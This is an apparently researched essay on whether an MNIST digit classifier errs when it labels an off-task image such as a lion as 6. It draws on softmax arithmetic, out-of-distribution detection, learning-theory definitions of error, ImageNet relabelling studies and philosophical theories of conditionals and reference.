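# Is it an error when a digit recognizer labels a lion as a 6?

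## The lion labelled 6 and the argument that it is no error

A handwritten-digit recognizer is a program that takes a small picture of a numeral and returns one of the digits 0 to 9. It is a classifier, which means it assigns each input one label from a fixed list, called its label set. The recognizer's label set contains only the ten digits, so it has no label for "lion" or "not a digit". Given a picture of a lion, it will still return a digit, such as 6.

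Most people's first reaction to a digit recognizer labelling a lion as a 6 is that the program has made a mistake. One argument holds that it hasn't, because errors exist only relative to the task people trained the system for, and the task of reading digits doesn't include lions. Whether this argument works depends on what an error is and where the standard for a trained system comes from. That is partly a question about machine learning and partly an older philosophical question about how a physical state can be false of something.

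### From a picture to a digit

Digit recognizers are usually trained on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. According to ConX's *The MNIST Dataset*, a page of software documentation, MNIST's makers scaled the digits to one size and centred each in a square grid. High-school students and US Census Bureau employees wrote the digits. Michael Nielsen writes that 60,000 of the pictures are used for training, and that each is 28 by 28 grey pixels. The program therefore receives each picture as a list of 784 brightness values.

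A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers. This one turns the 784 brightness values into ten scores, one per digit. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Training means running the formula on many pictures whose digits are already known, and adjusting the numbers slightly each time so that the right digit's score rises relative to the others. The small network in *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from the animated mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, has 13,002 adjustable numbers and labels about 96% of new digits correctly. More modern designs reach 99.75%.

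The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A rule called softmax turns them into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all ten. With s₀ to s₉ for the scores, the probability of digit i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉)).

All ten results are positive and they sum to 1. The program returns the digit with the largest.

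Suppose the network is given the lion and its scores are 12 for "6", 5 for "5" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Since e¹² is about 162,755, e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the sum is 162,755 + 148 + 8, or 162,911. The digit 6 therefore has a probability of 162,755 / 162,911, or about 0.999. The digit 5 has a probability of about 0.0009, and each of the others about 0.000006. People in the field call the largest of the ten probabilities the network's "confidence", but the word doesn't have to mean anything more than that number.

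The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from all ten would not change them. The 0.999 therefore measures how far 6 is ahead of the other digits, not whether any digit fits the picture. It also depends on how the scores are scaled. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives a version of softmax that first divides every score by a constant, the temperature. Engineers can tune the temperature so that confidence better matches the actual rate of correct answers. At a temperature of 10, the lion's scores would give "6" a probability of about 0.26. The label would still be 6, so if labelling a lion 6 is wrong, lowering the confidence does not fix it.

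### A chicken labelled 5

Emilien Dupont (2018) tested a similar case in *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*. Dupont trained a network on MNIST until it labelled about 98% of test digits correctly, then converted a picture of a chicken to the format of the digits (grey, and in this case 32 by 32 pixels) and ran it through. Dupont hoped the network would give each digit a probability close to 10%. It gave 5 a probability of 99.9%, higher than it gave for many handwritten 5s.

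One chicken could be a fluke, so Dupont repeated the test with 10,000 pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The network labelled 63.4% of them as some digit with more than 99% confidence, 74.3% with more than 95%, and 88.9% with more than 75%. 3Blue1Brown got a confident 5 from random noise and attributes this partly to training that rewarded only full confidence. More elaborate methods of estimating uncertainty help only partly. Valdenegro-Toro pairs the same digit and clothing collections using a technique that makes many predictions with random parts of the network switched off, and some clothing images still get very low uncertainty.

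Dupont's remedy was to label a picture only if it is probable enough under a generative model, and otherwise to reject it. A generative model is a model of what the training pictures look like. Dupont used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short random code and then rebuilds the picture from it. After training on digits, the network gives a lower bound on the probability of any new picture under the model, and this bound is typically low for a picture it rebuilds badly. It rebuilt the test digit well but not the chicken. When Dupont ranked 10,000 digits and 10,000 clothing images by this bound, the two groups separated much more cleanly than they had by confidence.

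That result did not always generalize. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that generative models trained on photographs of subjects such as dogs and trucks assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. It reports a similar reversal with other pairs of image collections, including clothing and digits. Chauhan (2022), in *Robust Outlier Detection by De Biasing VAE Likelihoods*, replies that light corrections make the check robust for variational autoencoders.

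Even a perfect check of this kind would not settle whether the network's answer for the lion is an error, because the check only detects out-of-distribution inputs. An input is out-of-distribution if the training distribution, the probabilistic source of the training examples, would never or almost never produce it. The lion is out-of-distribution, but it is also off-task, meaning that none of the classifier's labels applies to it. An input can be out-of-distribution without being off-task. MNIST centres every digit, so a tiny 7 in the corner of the grid is out-of-distribution, but the label 7 still applies to it, and a network that returns 1 is wrong on almost any account. The dispute is about off-task inputs like the lion, for which the network has no correct label to return.

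### The argument from the task

Spelled out, the argument that "6" is no error runs as follows.

1. An error is a departure from a standard of correctness.
2. The standard for a trained system is its training task.
3. That task gives no correct answer for a lion.
4. So the output "6" is no error.

The first premise is hard to dispute. "Colour" is a spelling mistake in an American newspaper but not in a British one, so whether it is a mistake depends on the standard chosen.

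The second premise is appealing because a network is a formula. When the lion goes in, the computer multiplies and adds exactly as the formula prescribes, just as it does when it correctly labels a handwritten 6. The standard for calling one output right and another wrong has to come from outside the formula, and the obvious candidate is the task. A task here is what a system is supposed to do, including which inputs it must handle and which answer is right for each. 3Blue1Brown comes close to this idea in describing the network's entire universe as "nothing but clearly defined unmoving digits centered on a tiny grid". But in the same lesson, 3Blue1Brown also calls the network's answer to random noise nonsense, so the lesson supports the argument only partly at best.

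The third premise then looks like a plain description of the task, which pairs pictures of digits with digits and includes no picture of a lion.

Step (4) does not follow from (3) alone, because an answer can be incorrect even when no answer is correct. If a printing fault leaves a multiple-choice question with only false options, a pupil who ticks one of them has still ticked something false. The argument needs the further claim that an output is an error only if the training task makes another output correct. This is the task-relative view of error, and with it (4) does follow. The misprinted exam also gives this view some support, since examiners who discover the fault would normally strike the question, and no pupil would lose a mark for it.

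The argument supports only the conclusion that the network's output is not an error. Labelling the lion "6" could still be bad or harmful, and someone who uses a digit recognizer to control a zoo gate may well have made an error.

### The argument from falsehood

The opposing argument is just as short.

1. The output "6" means that the picture shows a 6.
2. The picture does not show a 6. It shows a lion.
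3. So the output is false.
4. To say what is false is to err.
5. So the output "6" is an error.

This argument is compatible with the claim that errors need a standard. Its standard is truth, which still applies to inputs outside the training material. A label can be false even if no label in the set is correct, just as the pupil's tick could be false without a true option elsewhere on the page.

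On the task-relative view, the network made no errors in Dupont's test on 10,000 clothing images, but on the opposing view, if its top digit counts as its answer each time, it made 10,000. The 63.4% confidence figure doesn't affect either count, because both arguments concern only the label.

Since nobody disputes that the picture shows a lion, a defender of the first argument has to attack premise (1) or premise (4) of the second. Ordinary usage supports premise (1). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a classifier for cats and dogs that outputs 0.9 for "cat", and interprets this to mean that the classifier is 90% sure the image depicts a cat. On that reading, the output is about the picture and can be false. The book's next example is a classifier for poisonous mushrooms, which would be useless to anyone who did not take its output as information about the mushroom.

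On a weaker reading, "6" means only that 6 is the nearest of the ten digits, which may be true of the lion. This reading appears on a MATLAB help forum, where Roda, in a question headed *CNN*, asked why an example network classified home-made pictures of other things as digits. The accepted reply, from 2019, was that the network had only ten digit classes, and that the predicted class would be close to what the picture looks like among the training digits. The weaker reading fits the arithmetic of softmax, which compares the digits only with one another. It fits less well with how people use the output on real digits, since a bank that reads a cheque wants to know what the digit is.

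### What technical writers take for granted

Researchers who work on such inputs nearly always write as if the second argument were right, but they seldom argue for it. Valdenegro-Toro tells students that a model given an input it was not trained on "will answer incorrectly". *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), which covers classifiers that must handle unknown classes, says that an unknown object far from the training data "will be misclassified", probably as an airplane. The two papers on generative models use the phrases "highly confident yet wrong" and "confident, yet incorrect".

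The same assumption is built into lists of what can go wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish three sources of error that lead image classifiers to "false predictions". One is pictures that belong to none of the training categories, such as a meerkat shown to a program that sorts apes from bears. They want to filter out bad outputs before anyone relies on them, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the meerkat's label is false or merely worthless. So their wording is weak evidence about what an error is.

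*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) includes the heading "Errors Caused by Unknown Data". Their example is a network trained on cats and dogs that is given a picture of a bird. They call the picture "a valid sample, but for a different task or domain". This is very nearly premise (3) of the first argument, yet they count the result as an error without explaining how the two claims are connected.

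The one apparent reason to call the label an error comes from Chin and Quinton (2022), in *Dynamic Object Comprehension*, a paper on headsets and phones that overlay digital objects on the physical world. They discuss classifiers built for the ImageNet competition, which had 1,000 classes and used only test pictures that belonged to one of them. They write that such a system "by definition will make a mistake" when shown anything else, because it can only choose among the classes it supports. The task-relative argument starts from the same fact, that no available answer is correct, but concludes that the label is not an error.

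The definition of a mistake cannot come from the competition, which never had to score a picture from outside the 1,000 classes. The paper then proposes new scoring rules that add the answer "out of scope" and count any supported class given to an out-of-scope picture as a false positive. Under those rules, such a label is a mistake by definition. But a defender of the task-relative view can agree with this, since adding a correct answer for strange pictures changes the task.

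Dupont's wording is less consistent than the others'. The post compares the chicken and the clothes to pictures that "fool" a network, which suggests error, but its conclusion calls the predictions "confident, but meaningless". A meaningless output cannot be false, so anyone who takes "meaningless" literally must reject the first premise of the argument from falsehood and needs another reason to call the chicken's 5 a mistake.

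## How learning theory defines error

The argument that "6" is no error judges a trained system by the task it was trained on. We can look for an exact statement of that standard in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples. Under the definition of error in its textbooks, a lion labelled 6 does not count as an error, for two separate reasons, only one of which supports the argument.

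### Loss, target function and error rate

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the definition with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The domain set X contains the objects that someone may want to label, here all papayas. The label set Y contains the possible labels, "tasty" and "not tasty". A probability distribution D describes how likely each papaya is to turn up in the market, and a target function c gives the correct label for each one. (The textbook calls this function f, and the letter c comes from a set of university lecture slides, *Computational Learning Theory*.) The newcomer knows neither D nor c and has only a sample of papayas already tasted. A learning program uses such a sample to produce a classifier h, which labels every member of X.

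Loss is a number for how bad an output is. The simplest kind, 0–1 loss, is 0 if h(x) equals c(x) and 1 if it doesn't. The error rate of h is its average loss on inputs drawn from D, which is the same as the probability of a wrong label:

err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ c(x)], for x drawn from D.

Engineers train neural networks with a smoother loss than the count of wrong answers, because that count doesn't show which way to adjust the network's parameters. For a digit recognizer, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right digit. With the lion's probabilities from the earlier example, about 0.999 for 6 and 0.0009 for 5, the loss would be about 0.001 if 6 were the right digit and about 7 if 5 were. Since no digit is right for a lion, neither this loss nor the count of wrong answers has a value for the lion image.

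Error in this sense is measured against D and c, and the training examples are only evidence about them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a classifier that memorizes the papayas in its sample and calls every other papaya "not tasty". It gets the whole sample right, but if half of all papayas are tasty, its error rate is 1/2. So the definition doesn't support a crude form of the argument, in which a network can be wrong only about pictures from its training set.

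### Two reasons the lion does not count

For the digit recognizer, D is the source of the handwritten digits and c gives the digit that somebody wrote. The first reason the lion does not count is that D gives pictures of lions a probability of zero. The error rate is a weighted average, and lions have no weight in it. The network could call every lion a 6, or spread them evenly over the ten digits, and err(h) would stay the same. (This is a point about lion pictures as a group. Any one exact picture of a handwritten 6 is also extremely improbable.)

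The second reason is that c has no value for a lion, so there is nothing to compare the "6" with. In the textbook, c labels every member of X, but X can be any set. If X contains only pictures of digits, the lion is not in it. If X contains every possible grid of 784 brightness values, the lion is in it, and somebody would have to make up a digit for c to assign to it. Whether the "6" was right would then depend on which digit they picked, so the result would be of little use for judging the network. It is more sensible to leave the lion out of X.

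These reasons don't always apply together. Suppose the recognizer, trained only on handwriting, labels a printed 6 in an unfamiliar typeface as an 8. Like the tiny 7 in the corner of the grid, this picture is out-of-distribution but not off-task. If D gives such pictures zero probability, the wrong label doesn't affect err(h), but c still assigns the picture the label 6. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) defines a prediction error as an object on which the trained classifier and the target function disagree. Labeling this 6 as an 8 is an error by that definition, however rare the typeface is.

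Restricting the task to handwriting, so that c has no value for print either, is a weak way to defend the argument that the lion's label is not an error. By the same reasoning, misreading a 7 with a bar through its stem would not be an error if nobody in the training set wrote sevens that way.

One version of the definition appears in *The PAC Model*, lecture notes from Tel Aviv University (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The notes define the error rate using a distribution D that produces pictures paired with their correct labels. The correct label for a picture is whichever label tends to come with it, so a picture that D never produces has no correct label. If this were the whole standard, no label for the unfamiliar 6 could be wrong, which is a good reason to think a task includes more than a distribution.

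A wrong label is therefore an error even if the input is improbable. If the lion's "6" is not an error, the reason must be that c has no value for the lion, so the argument holds at most for off-task inputs.

Meek proves that every prediction error has one of four causes: a training label is wrong, no learnable classifier fits the examples, the learning program misses one that does, or the training set lacks an example that would have corrected the error. To find the cause of an error on a new object, Meek adds the object to the training set with its correct label and retrains. Nobody could do this with the lion, because it has no correct label. But the proof covers only a "set of objects of interest" that somebody has already chosen, so it can't show that labels for other objects are never errors. Similarly, a railway's average delay leaves out cancelled trains because they have no arrival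 time, but a cancellation is still a failure.

### A chinchilla labelled "hamster"

An input can also come from the usual source and still have no correct label. ImageNet is a likely place to find such inputs, because its makers searched the web for pictures of each of its 1,000 classes and then asked people whether each picture showed the class, which could easily let in a picture of something else. One ImageNet photograph shows a chinchilla, which is not one of the classes, and a classifier gave it the label for the hamster class.

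The example comes from *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. A panel of five looked at the pictures, discussed their disagreements and voted. They found that in 298 cases the classifier was right, the answer was unclear or the official label was wrong. They attributed 64.0% of the remaining 378 mistakes to confusion between similar classes, 13.8% to misleading surroundings and 7.9% to untypical examples of a class. The other 14.3%, or 54 pictures, showed things outside the 1,000 classes, which the classifier had labelled as a similar class. A second classifier made 249 mistakes, of which 10.4% were of this last kind.

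The panel counted all of these as mistakes, but its verdict on the chinchilla photograph is not evidence against the task-relative view. The photograph's official label is "syringe", so the task made that the correct answer, and "hamster" is an error on either view. A test that separates the two views would need a photograph of a chinchilla with nothing else from the list in it.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the panel's sorting and applied it to 962 classifiers. For each mistake, the program finds the ten most similar training pictures. If any of them belongs to the same broad group as the classifier's answer, the program treats the picture as showing something from that group. A second model then picks the best name from a list of related terms, some of them outside ImageNet's classes. If that name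 is not an ImageNet class, the program classifies the mistake as out-of-vocabulary.

Peychev and colleagues rank such mistakes as minor. In their example, a classifier labeled a picture of butterflyfish "rock beauty", the name of a similar fish, when the official label was "coral reef". Here, too, the task supplied a correct answer. They say an ideal classifier could be expected to name something in the picture that is on the list, so their standard for these cases is close to the task-relative one. The category is not very stable. Of ViT-3B's mistakes, the program put 49 in it and the panel put 54, but only 20 were in both groups.

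Later relabelling has found clearer cases. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators review all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is used for testing. The annotators could answer "None of ImageNet classes", which an ordinary ImageNet classifier cannot, and had instructions to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt. They found that 1,886 of the photographs (3.8%) show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Chin and Quinton describe the ImageNet competition as one in which every test picture belonged to a class. That was evidently the plan, but it was not true of all the pictures.

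These photographs are off-task but in-distribution. They came from the same web searches as the rest and make up nearly 4% of the total, so nobody can exclude them from an error rate on the ground that D gives them no weight.

### Counting the lions

Suppose a digit recognizer misreads 50 of 10,000 handwritten digits, and someone adds 100 pictures of lions to the test. With the same network and outputs, the error rate is 0.50% (50 / 10,000) if the lions are left out and 1.49% (150 / 10,100) if each lion counts as an error.

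Nothing in the definition settles which figure is right. With L for the loss on a lion, the average loss over all 10,100 pictures is

(50 + 100 × L) / 10,100.

Setting L to 1 gives 1.49%, while setting it to 0 gives 0.495%, so adding lions makes the recognizer look very slightly better. The rule for 0–1 loss doesn't determine L, because it compares the output with c(x), and c is undefined for a lion. Giving c an eleventh value, "none of these", would determine L. But it would also change the task, as Chin and Quinton's scoring rules do, unless the task already included that answer.

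ImageNet researchers have faced the same choice and have made it differently. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to check labels that a set of classifiers had proposed. This left 3,163 of the 50,000 validation photographs without a label, and the researchers discarded them. Volkov and colleagues also leave out photographs with no valid class. But an earlier paper by largely the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), found 1,345 such photographs among 31,250 and counted every prediction on them as correct, because there was no meaningful label to check a prediction against.

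The choice affects the error rates but not the ranking of the classifiers. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in that paper, has a published accuracy of 90.04%, or an error rate of 9.96%. Leaving out the 1,345 photographs would raise its error rate to about 10.4%, and counting them all as errors would raise it to about 14.3%. The ranking would stay the same because the same photographs would be left out or counted as errors for every classifier. That may be why the researchers spend so little time defending their choice.

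Every ImageNet photograph has an original label, even if it shows nothing on the list of classes, and a classifier is marked correct on such a photograph only if it gives the same false label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined 1,892 validation photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong according to the original labels. Among the 1,833 for which new annotations gave a definite answer, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A label counts as wrong here whether the photograph shows a different ImageNet class or none at all. The exact figures depend on who does the relabelling, since the two sets of new labels Guo used agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs.

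None of these scoring rules is good evidence about what an error is. To calculate accuracy, Kisel and colleagues needed a rule for pictures that show nothing on the list. They counted every label for such a picture as correct, but they presumably don't believe that every such label is true. Likewise, a rule that excludes these pictures doesn't show that their labels aren't errors.

### From a star's position to a desired response

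The technical sense of "error" is fairly recent. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025) compares it with an older statistical sense that came from astronomy. Astronomers who measured the same thing several times got different results. From the late sixteenth century, a growing number took the average instead of picking the observation they trusted most. By the early nineteenth century, mathematicians such as Gauss and Laplace had worked out a bell-shaped curve for how measurements scatter around the true value. In this older sense, an error was the distance between a measurement and the unknown true value.

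The curve was so successful that some people took it for a law of nature. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found similar curves in measurements of human bodies and in crime figures, and treated the average person as a real type from which individuals deviate. People gave up the idea of a universal law of error because researchers in heredity and other fields kept finding data that followed different curves.

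Campolo traces the second sense through the twentieth century. In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald used "loss" for the cost of an error, which manufacturers can often state in money. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, later described error as the difference between the response obtained and the one desired. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used that difference to train networks with several layers, working backwards from the output to adjust each connection. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of learning theory, then distinguished types of task by their loss functions, with 0–1 loss for recognizing patterns and squared loss for predicting quantities. By then the correct answers were known in advance, as a list of inputs paired with desired outputs.

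This history helps explain why the argument from the task can seem obvious to one person and absurd to another. An astronomer's measurement of a star's position can be wrong even if no one has set a task, because the star has an actual position. Rosenblatt's definition of error, by contrast, requires a desired response, and people who train digit recognizers have no desired response to lions.

But a change in how people use a word doesn't show which use is right for the lion. Rosenblatt wanted a quantity for correcting a network, and an input with no desired response gives no such quantity, whether or not the network's answer is false. For digits, the desired response is also the true one. A picture in MNIST is labelled 6 because somebody wrote a 6, so the two senses of error agree on every correctly labelled digit.

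## What the output "6" says about the picture

The argument from falsehood works only if the output "6" means that the picture shows a 6. But the network returns only a number, which people can interpret in several ways. Four of these interpretations lead to different verdicts on the lion. The last column of the table checks whether each interpretation makes the output for a misread 8 false, because one that doesn't can't explain what is wrong with ordinary misreadings.

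| What "6" means | Lion labelled 6 | Handwritten 8 labelled 6 |
|---|---|---|
| This picture shows a 6. | False | False |
| If this is a digit, it is a 6. | True or neither, depending on what "if" means | False |
| The digit in this picture is a 6. | False or neither, depending on the theory of "the" | False |
| Nothing, until someone reads it. | Neither | Neither |

If the output "6" means unconditionally that the picture shows a 6, then it is false of the lion, and opponents of the task-relative view have the premise their argument needs. People often use the output this way. A bank paying out on a cheque, for example, treats the output as the amount, without the condition "if these are digits."

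The other extreme is to treat the output as only a number. A network trained on ten kinds of clothing also returns a number from 0 to 9, and there 6 might stand for a shirt. The number refers to a digit or a shirt only if something outside the arithmetic connects it to one. On this reading, labeling the lion as a 6 is not an error, but neither is giving an 8 the wrong label. It therefore doesn't help someone who thinks the network makes errors about digits but not about lions.

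### "If this is a digit"

The task-relative view is easier to defend if the output is read as the conditional "if this picture shows a digit, it shows a 6." That reading makes sense because people built the recognizer to read digits and expect to give it digits. The lion picture doesn't show a digit, so whether the conditional is true of it depends on what "if" means, which philosophers still dispute.

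Logic textbooks define "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. This is called the material conditional. Since the lion is not a digit, "if this is a digit, it is a 6" is true, but so is the same statement with any of the other nine digits in place of 6. Any label would therefore be correct for a lion, which is more than the argument from the task was meant to prove.

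The encyclopedia article *Indicative Conditionals* (Edgington, 2001) illustrates the problem with a form that asks, "If you have children, how many children do you have?" A childless person can't justify answering "17" by saying that the material conditional is true. The sensible answer is "not applicable", and a digit recognizer can't give that kind of answer.

The network's probabilities don't fit the material conditional either. Its probability is

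P(not A) + P(A) × P(B given A).

Edgington asks how likely it is that if a die lands on an even number, it lands on 6. Most people say 1/3. The material conditional has a probability of 2/3, because a throw of 1, 3 or 5 also makes it true. Let q be the probability that a picture is not a digit. There are ten material conditionals of the form "if the picture is a digit, it is a 6", one for each digit, and their probabilities add up to 10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 9q. For a picture that is certainly a lion, the total is 10, whereas the network's ten probabilities always add up to 1.

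A conditional bet is a closer match. Someone who bets that a horse will win if it runs gets the stake back if it doesn't run. According to Edgington, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1936 that conditionals work similarly: "if A, then B" is true if A and B both hold, false if A holds without B, and undefined if A is false. Edgington defends a related view, on which a person who says "if A, then B" asserts B on the condition that A is true. If A is false, the person has asserted nothing but has still expressed a conditional belief. The strength of that belief should be the conditional probability of B given A, P(A and B) / P(A).

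On either view, the lion's "6" is neither true nor false. The defender wants this result because it blocks the argument from falsehood without making every label correct.

On some theories, a conditional can be false even when its condition is not met. "If you touch that wire, you will get a shock" seems false if the wire is dead, even if nobody touches it. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, its truth depends on what happens in a possible situation where you touch the wire and as little else as possible is different. For the lion, the question is which digit the picture would show if it showed a digit and otherwise changed as little as possible. For most lions there is probably no answer, though the answer might be 6 for a lion curled up asleep with its tail in the air.

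It is hard to tell from ordinary use whether people mean the flat statement or the conditional, because the two agree on every picture of a digit and differ only when the picture shows something else. On the conditional reading, someone who gives the recognizer a lion and concludes "this is a 6" has made the mistake themselves, by adding the false premise that the picture is a digit.

### "The digit in this picture"

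The output might instead mean "the digit in this picture is a 6". This takes for granted that there is a digit, which a conditional would not. Philosophers have argued about such sentences for over a century, usually using the example of the present King of France.

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that "the King of France is bald" is plainly false because France has no king. On his analysis, the sentence means that there is exactly one King of France and that he is bald. The recognizer's output would likewise mean that the picture contains exactly one digit and that this digit is a 6, which is false of the lion picture. Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, replied that a speaker who uses the phrase "the King of France" implies that there is such a person but doesn't assert it, so if there is no king, the statement is neither true nor false. On this view, the output "6" for the lion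 would also be neither true nor false.

Tensmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell, who was not much impressed by Strawson's answer, called the choice of what to count as false "purely a verbal question". If he was right, part of the dispute about the lion is verbal too. Strawson's answer also does not show that the network made no error. Someone who sincerely says that the King of France is bald has made some kind of mistake, whether or not we call the statement false.

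In *Experimenting with the king of France*, Abrusán and Szendrői (2013) tested how ordinary speakers judge sentences about things that don't exist. They gave 33 English speakers what looked like a trivia quiz, with the possible answers "true", "false" and "can't say". They mixed in sentences about eight nonexistent things, including the King of France, the Pope's wife and the volcanoes of Kent. For simple sentences such as "The king of France is bald", fewer than 20% of the answers were "can't say", and most were "false".

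This seems to support Russell, but only 21.3% of the answers to sentences such as "The king of France isn't bald" were "true". Participants answered "true" more often when the denial mentioned something else they could check, as in "The king of France is not on a state visit to Australia this week". Abrusán and Szendrői point out that people can reject a sentence without being willing to accept its denial, so a click on "false" may not mean they think the sentence is false. They argue that both theories can accommodate the results with some extra assumptions.

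That last finding matters for the lion, because there is a picture to check. Strawson came to accept a similar point in *Identifying reference and truth-values* (1964), which limited the theory to some cases of failed reference. One of Strawson's examples, which Abrusán and Szendrői discuss, is a sentence saying that the King of France visited an exhibition yesterday. The sentence is about the exhibition, which exists, so it is false. "This picture shows the digit 6" is likewise about the picture. So this defence works only if the output is about a digit rather than the picture. Since the recognizer always receives a picture and only sometimes receives a digit, the picture seems the more natural subject, and the conditional reading remains the better defence.

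### What the ten probabilities compare

The best support for the conditional reading is that softmax compares the digits only with one another. To see why, add the same amount c to every score. The probability of digit i becomes

exp(sᵢ + c) / (exp(s₀ + c) + … + exp(s₉ + c)) = exp(c) exp(sᵢ) / (exp(c) × [exp(s₀) + … + exp(s₉)]).

The factor exp(c) cancels, which leaves the original probability. The amount can even differ from picture to picture.

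Suppose a handwritten 6 gets a score of 12 for "6", 5 for "5" and 0 for each of the other digits, while the lion's scores are each 100 lower, at −88, −95 and −100. If the scores measured how well each digit fits, every digit would fit the lion terribly. Yet both pictures get the same probabilities, with 0.999 for "6". *ZeroPoint* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, explains that, in general, options that are all equally bad get the same probabilities as options that are all equally good, and one that is only slightly less bad than the rest gets most of the probability.

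We can also derive the conditional directly. Imagine an eleventh score, u, for "not a digit", and write S for exp(s₀) + … + exp(s₉). With eleven options,

P(6) = exp(s₆) / (S + exp(u)) and P(digit) = S / (S + exp(u)).

Dividing P(6) by P(digit) gives the probability of a 6 given that the picture is a digit:

P(6 given digit) = exp(s₆) / S.

This is the ordinary softmax probability, which does not depend on u. With scores of 12, 5 and eight zeros, S is 162,911. The probability that the picture is a digit is then 0.99999 if u is 0 and about 0.0003 if u is 20. The probability of a 6 given a digit is 0.999 in both cases, so we can't tell from the network's 0.999 whether the picture is a digit.

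The scores could carry more information than the probabilities do. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the logarithm of S as a measure of how probable the picture itself is. Unlike the probabilities, this measure changes when the same amount is added to all ten scores. It is about 12 for the handwritten 6 and about −88 for the lion. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't tie the general level of the scores to whether a picture shows a digit.

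Low confidence can still be a useful warning in practice if a particular network tends to assign lower confidence to strange pictures than to digits. The output would still be a comparison among ten digits, not a claim that one of them fits the picture.

The arithmetic also can't prove that people use the output as a comparison. When the culprit isn't in a police line-up, a witness may still pick the man who looks most like him. The witness has only compared the men in the line, but the police may well treat the choice as an identification.

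### People who must pick a label

The psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put people in roughly the network's position. They used 48 computer-generated patterns that an image classifier called AlexNet had labelled as familiar things, such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". In one experiment, 200 people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one from another pattern, and guessed which the machine had chosen. The participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When a new group chose from all 48 labels, 88% of the people matched the machine more often than chance.

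Another group was not told about a machine. They were asked "What is this?" and instructed to choose the label they would pick from the 48 if they had to. This time 90% of them matched AlexNet more often than chance. Presumably few of those who picked "bagel" for a golden blob believed they were looking at a bagel. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is one. People can make that distinction, while classifiers are limited to "picking whichever label in their repertoire best matches an image". A forced answer of this kind is easier to understand as "if I had to pick a label, I would pick bagel" than as a false claim that the image shows a bagel.

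Zhou and Firestone also used 100 handwritten digits that other researchers had altered until a network misclassified them. People had to guess which wrong label the network had given, and 89% of them did better than chance. Unlike the lion, these pictures show digits. An altered 4 is still a 4, so the label 7 is wrong on every reading of the output except the one that treats it as a bare number.

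*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that counting the people who beat chance makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random matches the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing with it. By the paper's calculation, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that standard. The average person matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of them. For the altered digits, the average was 16%, against 11% by chance.

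Their own experiments show how much people's agreement with a network's label depends on the alternatives offered. One pattern is a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. For ten patterns like this, people who chose between the network's label and three random ones agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Another group chose between the network's label and alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern, which for the orange curve were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People had picked "volcano" mainly because the random alternatives were poor matches. When a digit recognizer is shown a lion, all the alternatives to "6" are poor matches too, so the output "6" tells us very little about the lion.

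The experiment closest to the lion case used patterns that had fooled networks trained on handwritten digits. People chose among ten digits, so they would match the network's answer 10% of the time by chance. They did slightly better than chance for patterns with regular shapes and no better for patterns that looked like noise. If the noise resembled one digit more than the others, people couldn't see the resemblance.

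Dujmović and colleagues also selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten image classifiers had given the same label, so the classifiers were responding to something in common rather than choosing at random. People went by something else. They chose that label less often than chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the pattern. People and networks may not differ completely, though. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small alterations designed to mislead networks also affect people.

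### False labels and unwarranted confidence

A claim can be true but unwarranted, as when someone declares rain certain because of a coin toss and happens to be right. A claim can also be unwarranted without being true or false. Someone who knows nothing about racing might be 99.9% confident that a certain horse will win if it runs. If the horse doesn't run, the prediction is neither true nor false, but the confidence was still unreasonable.

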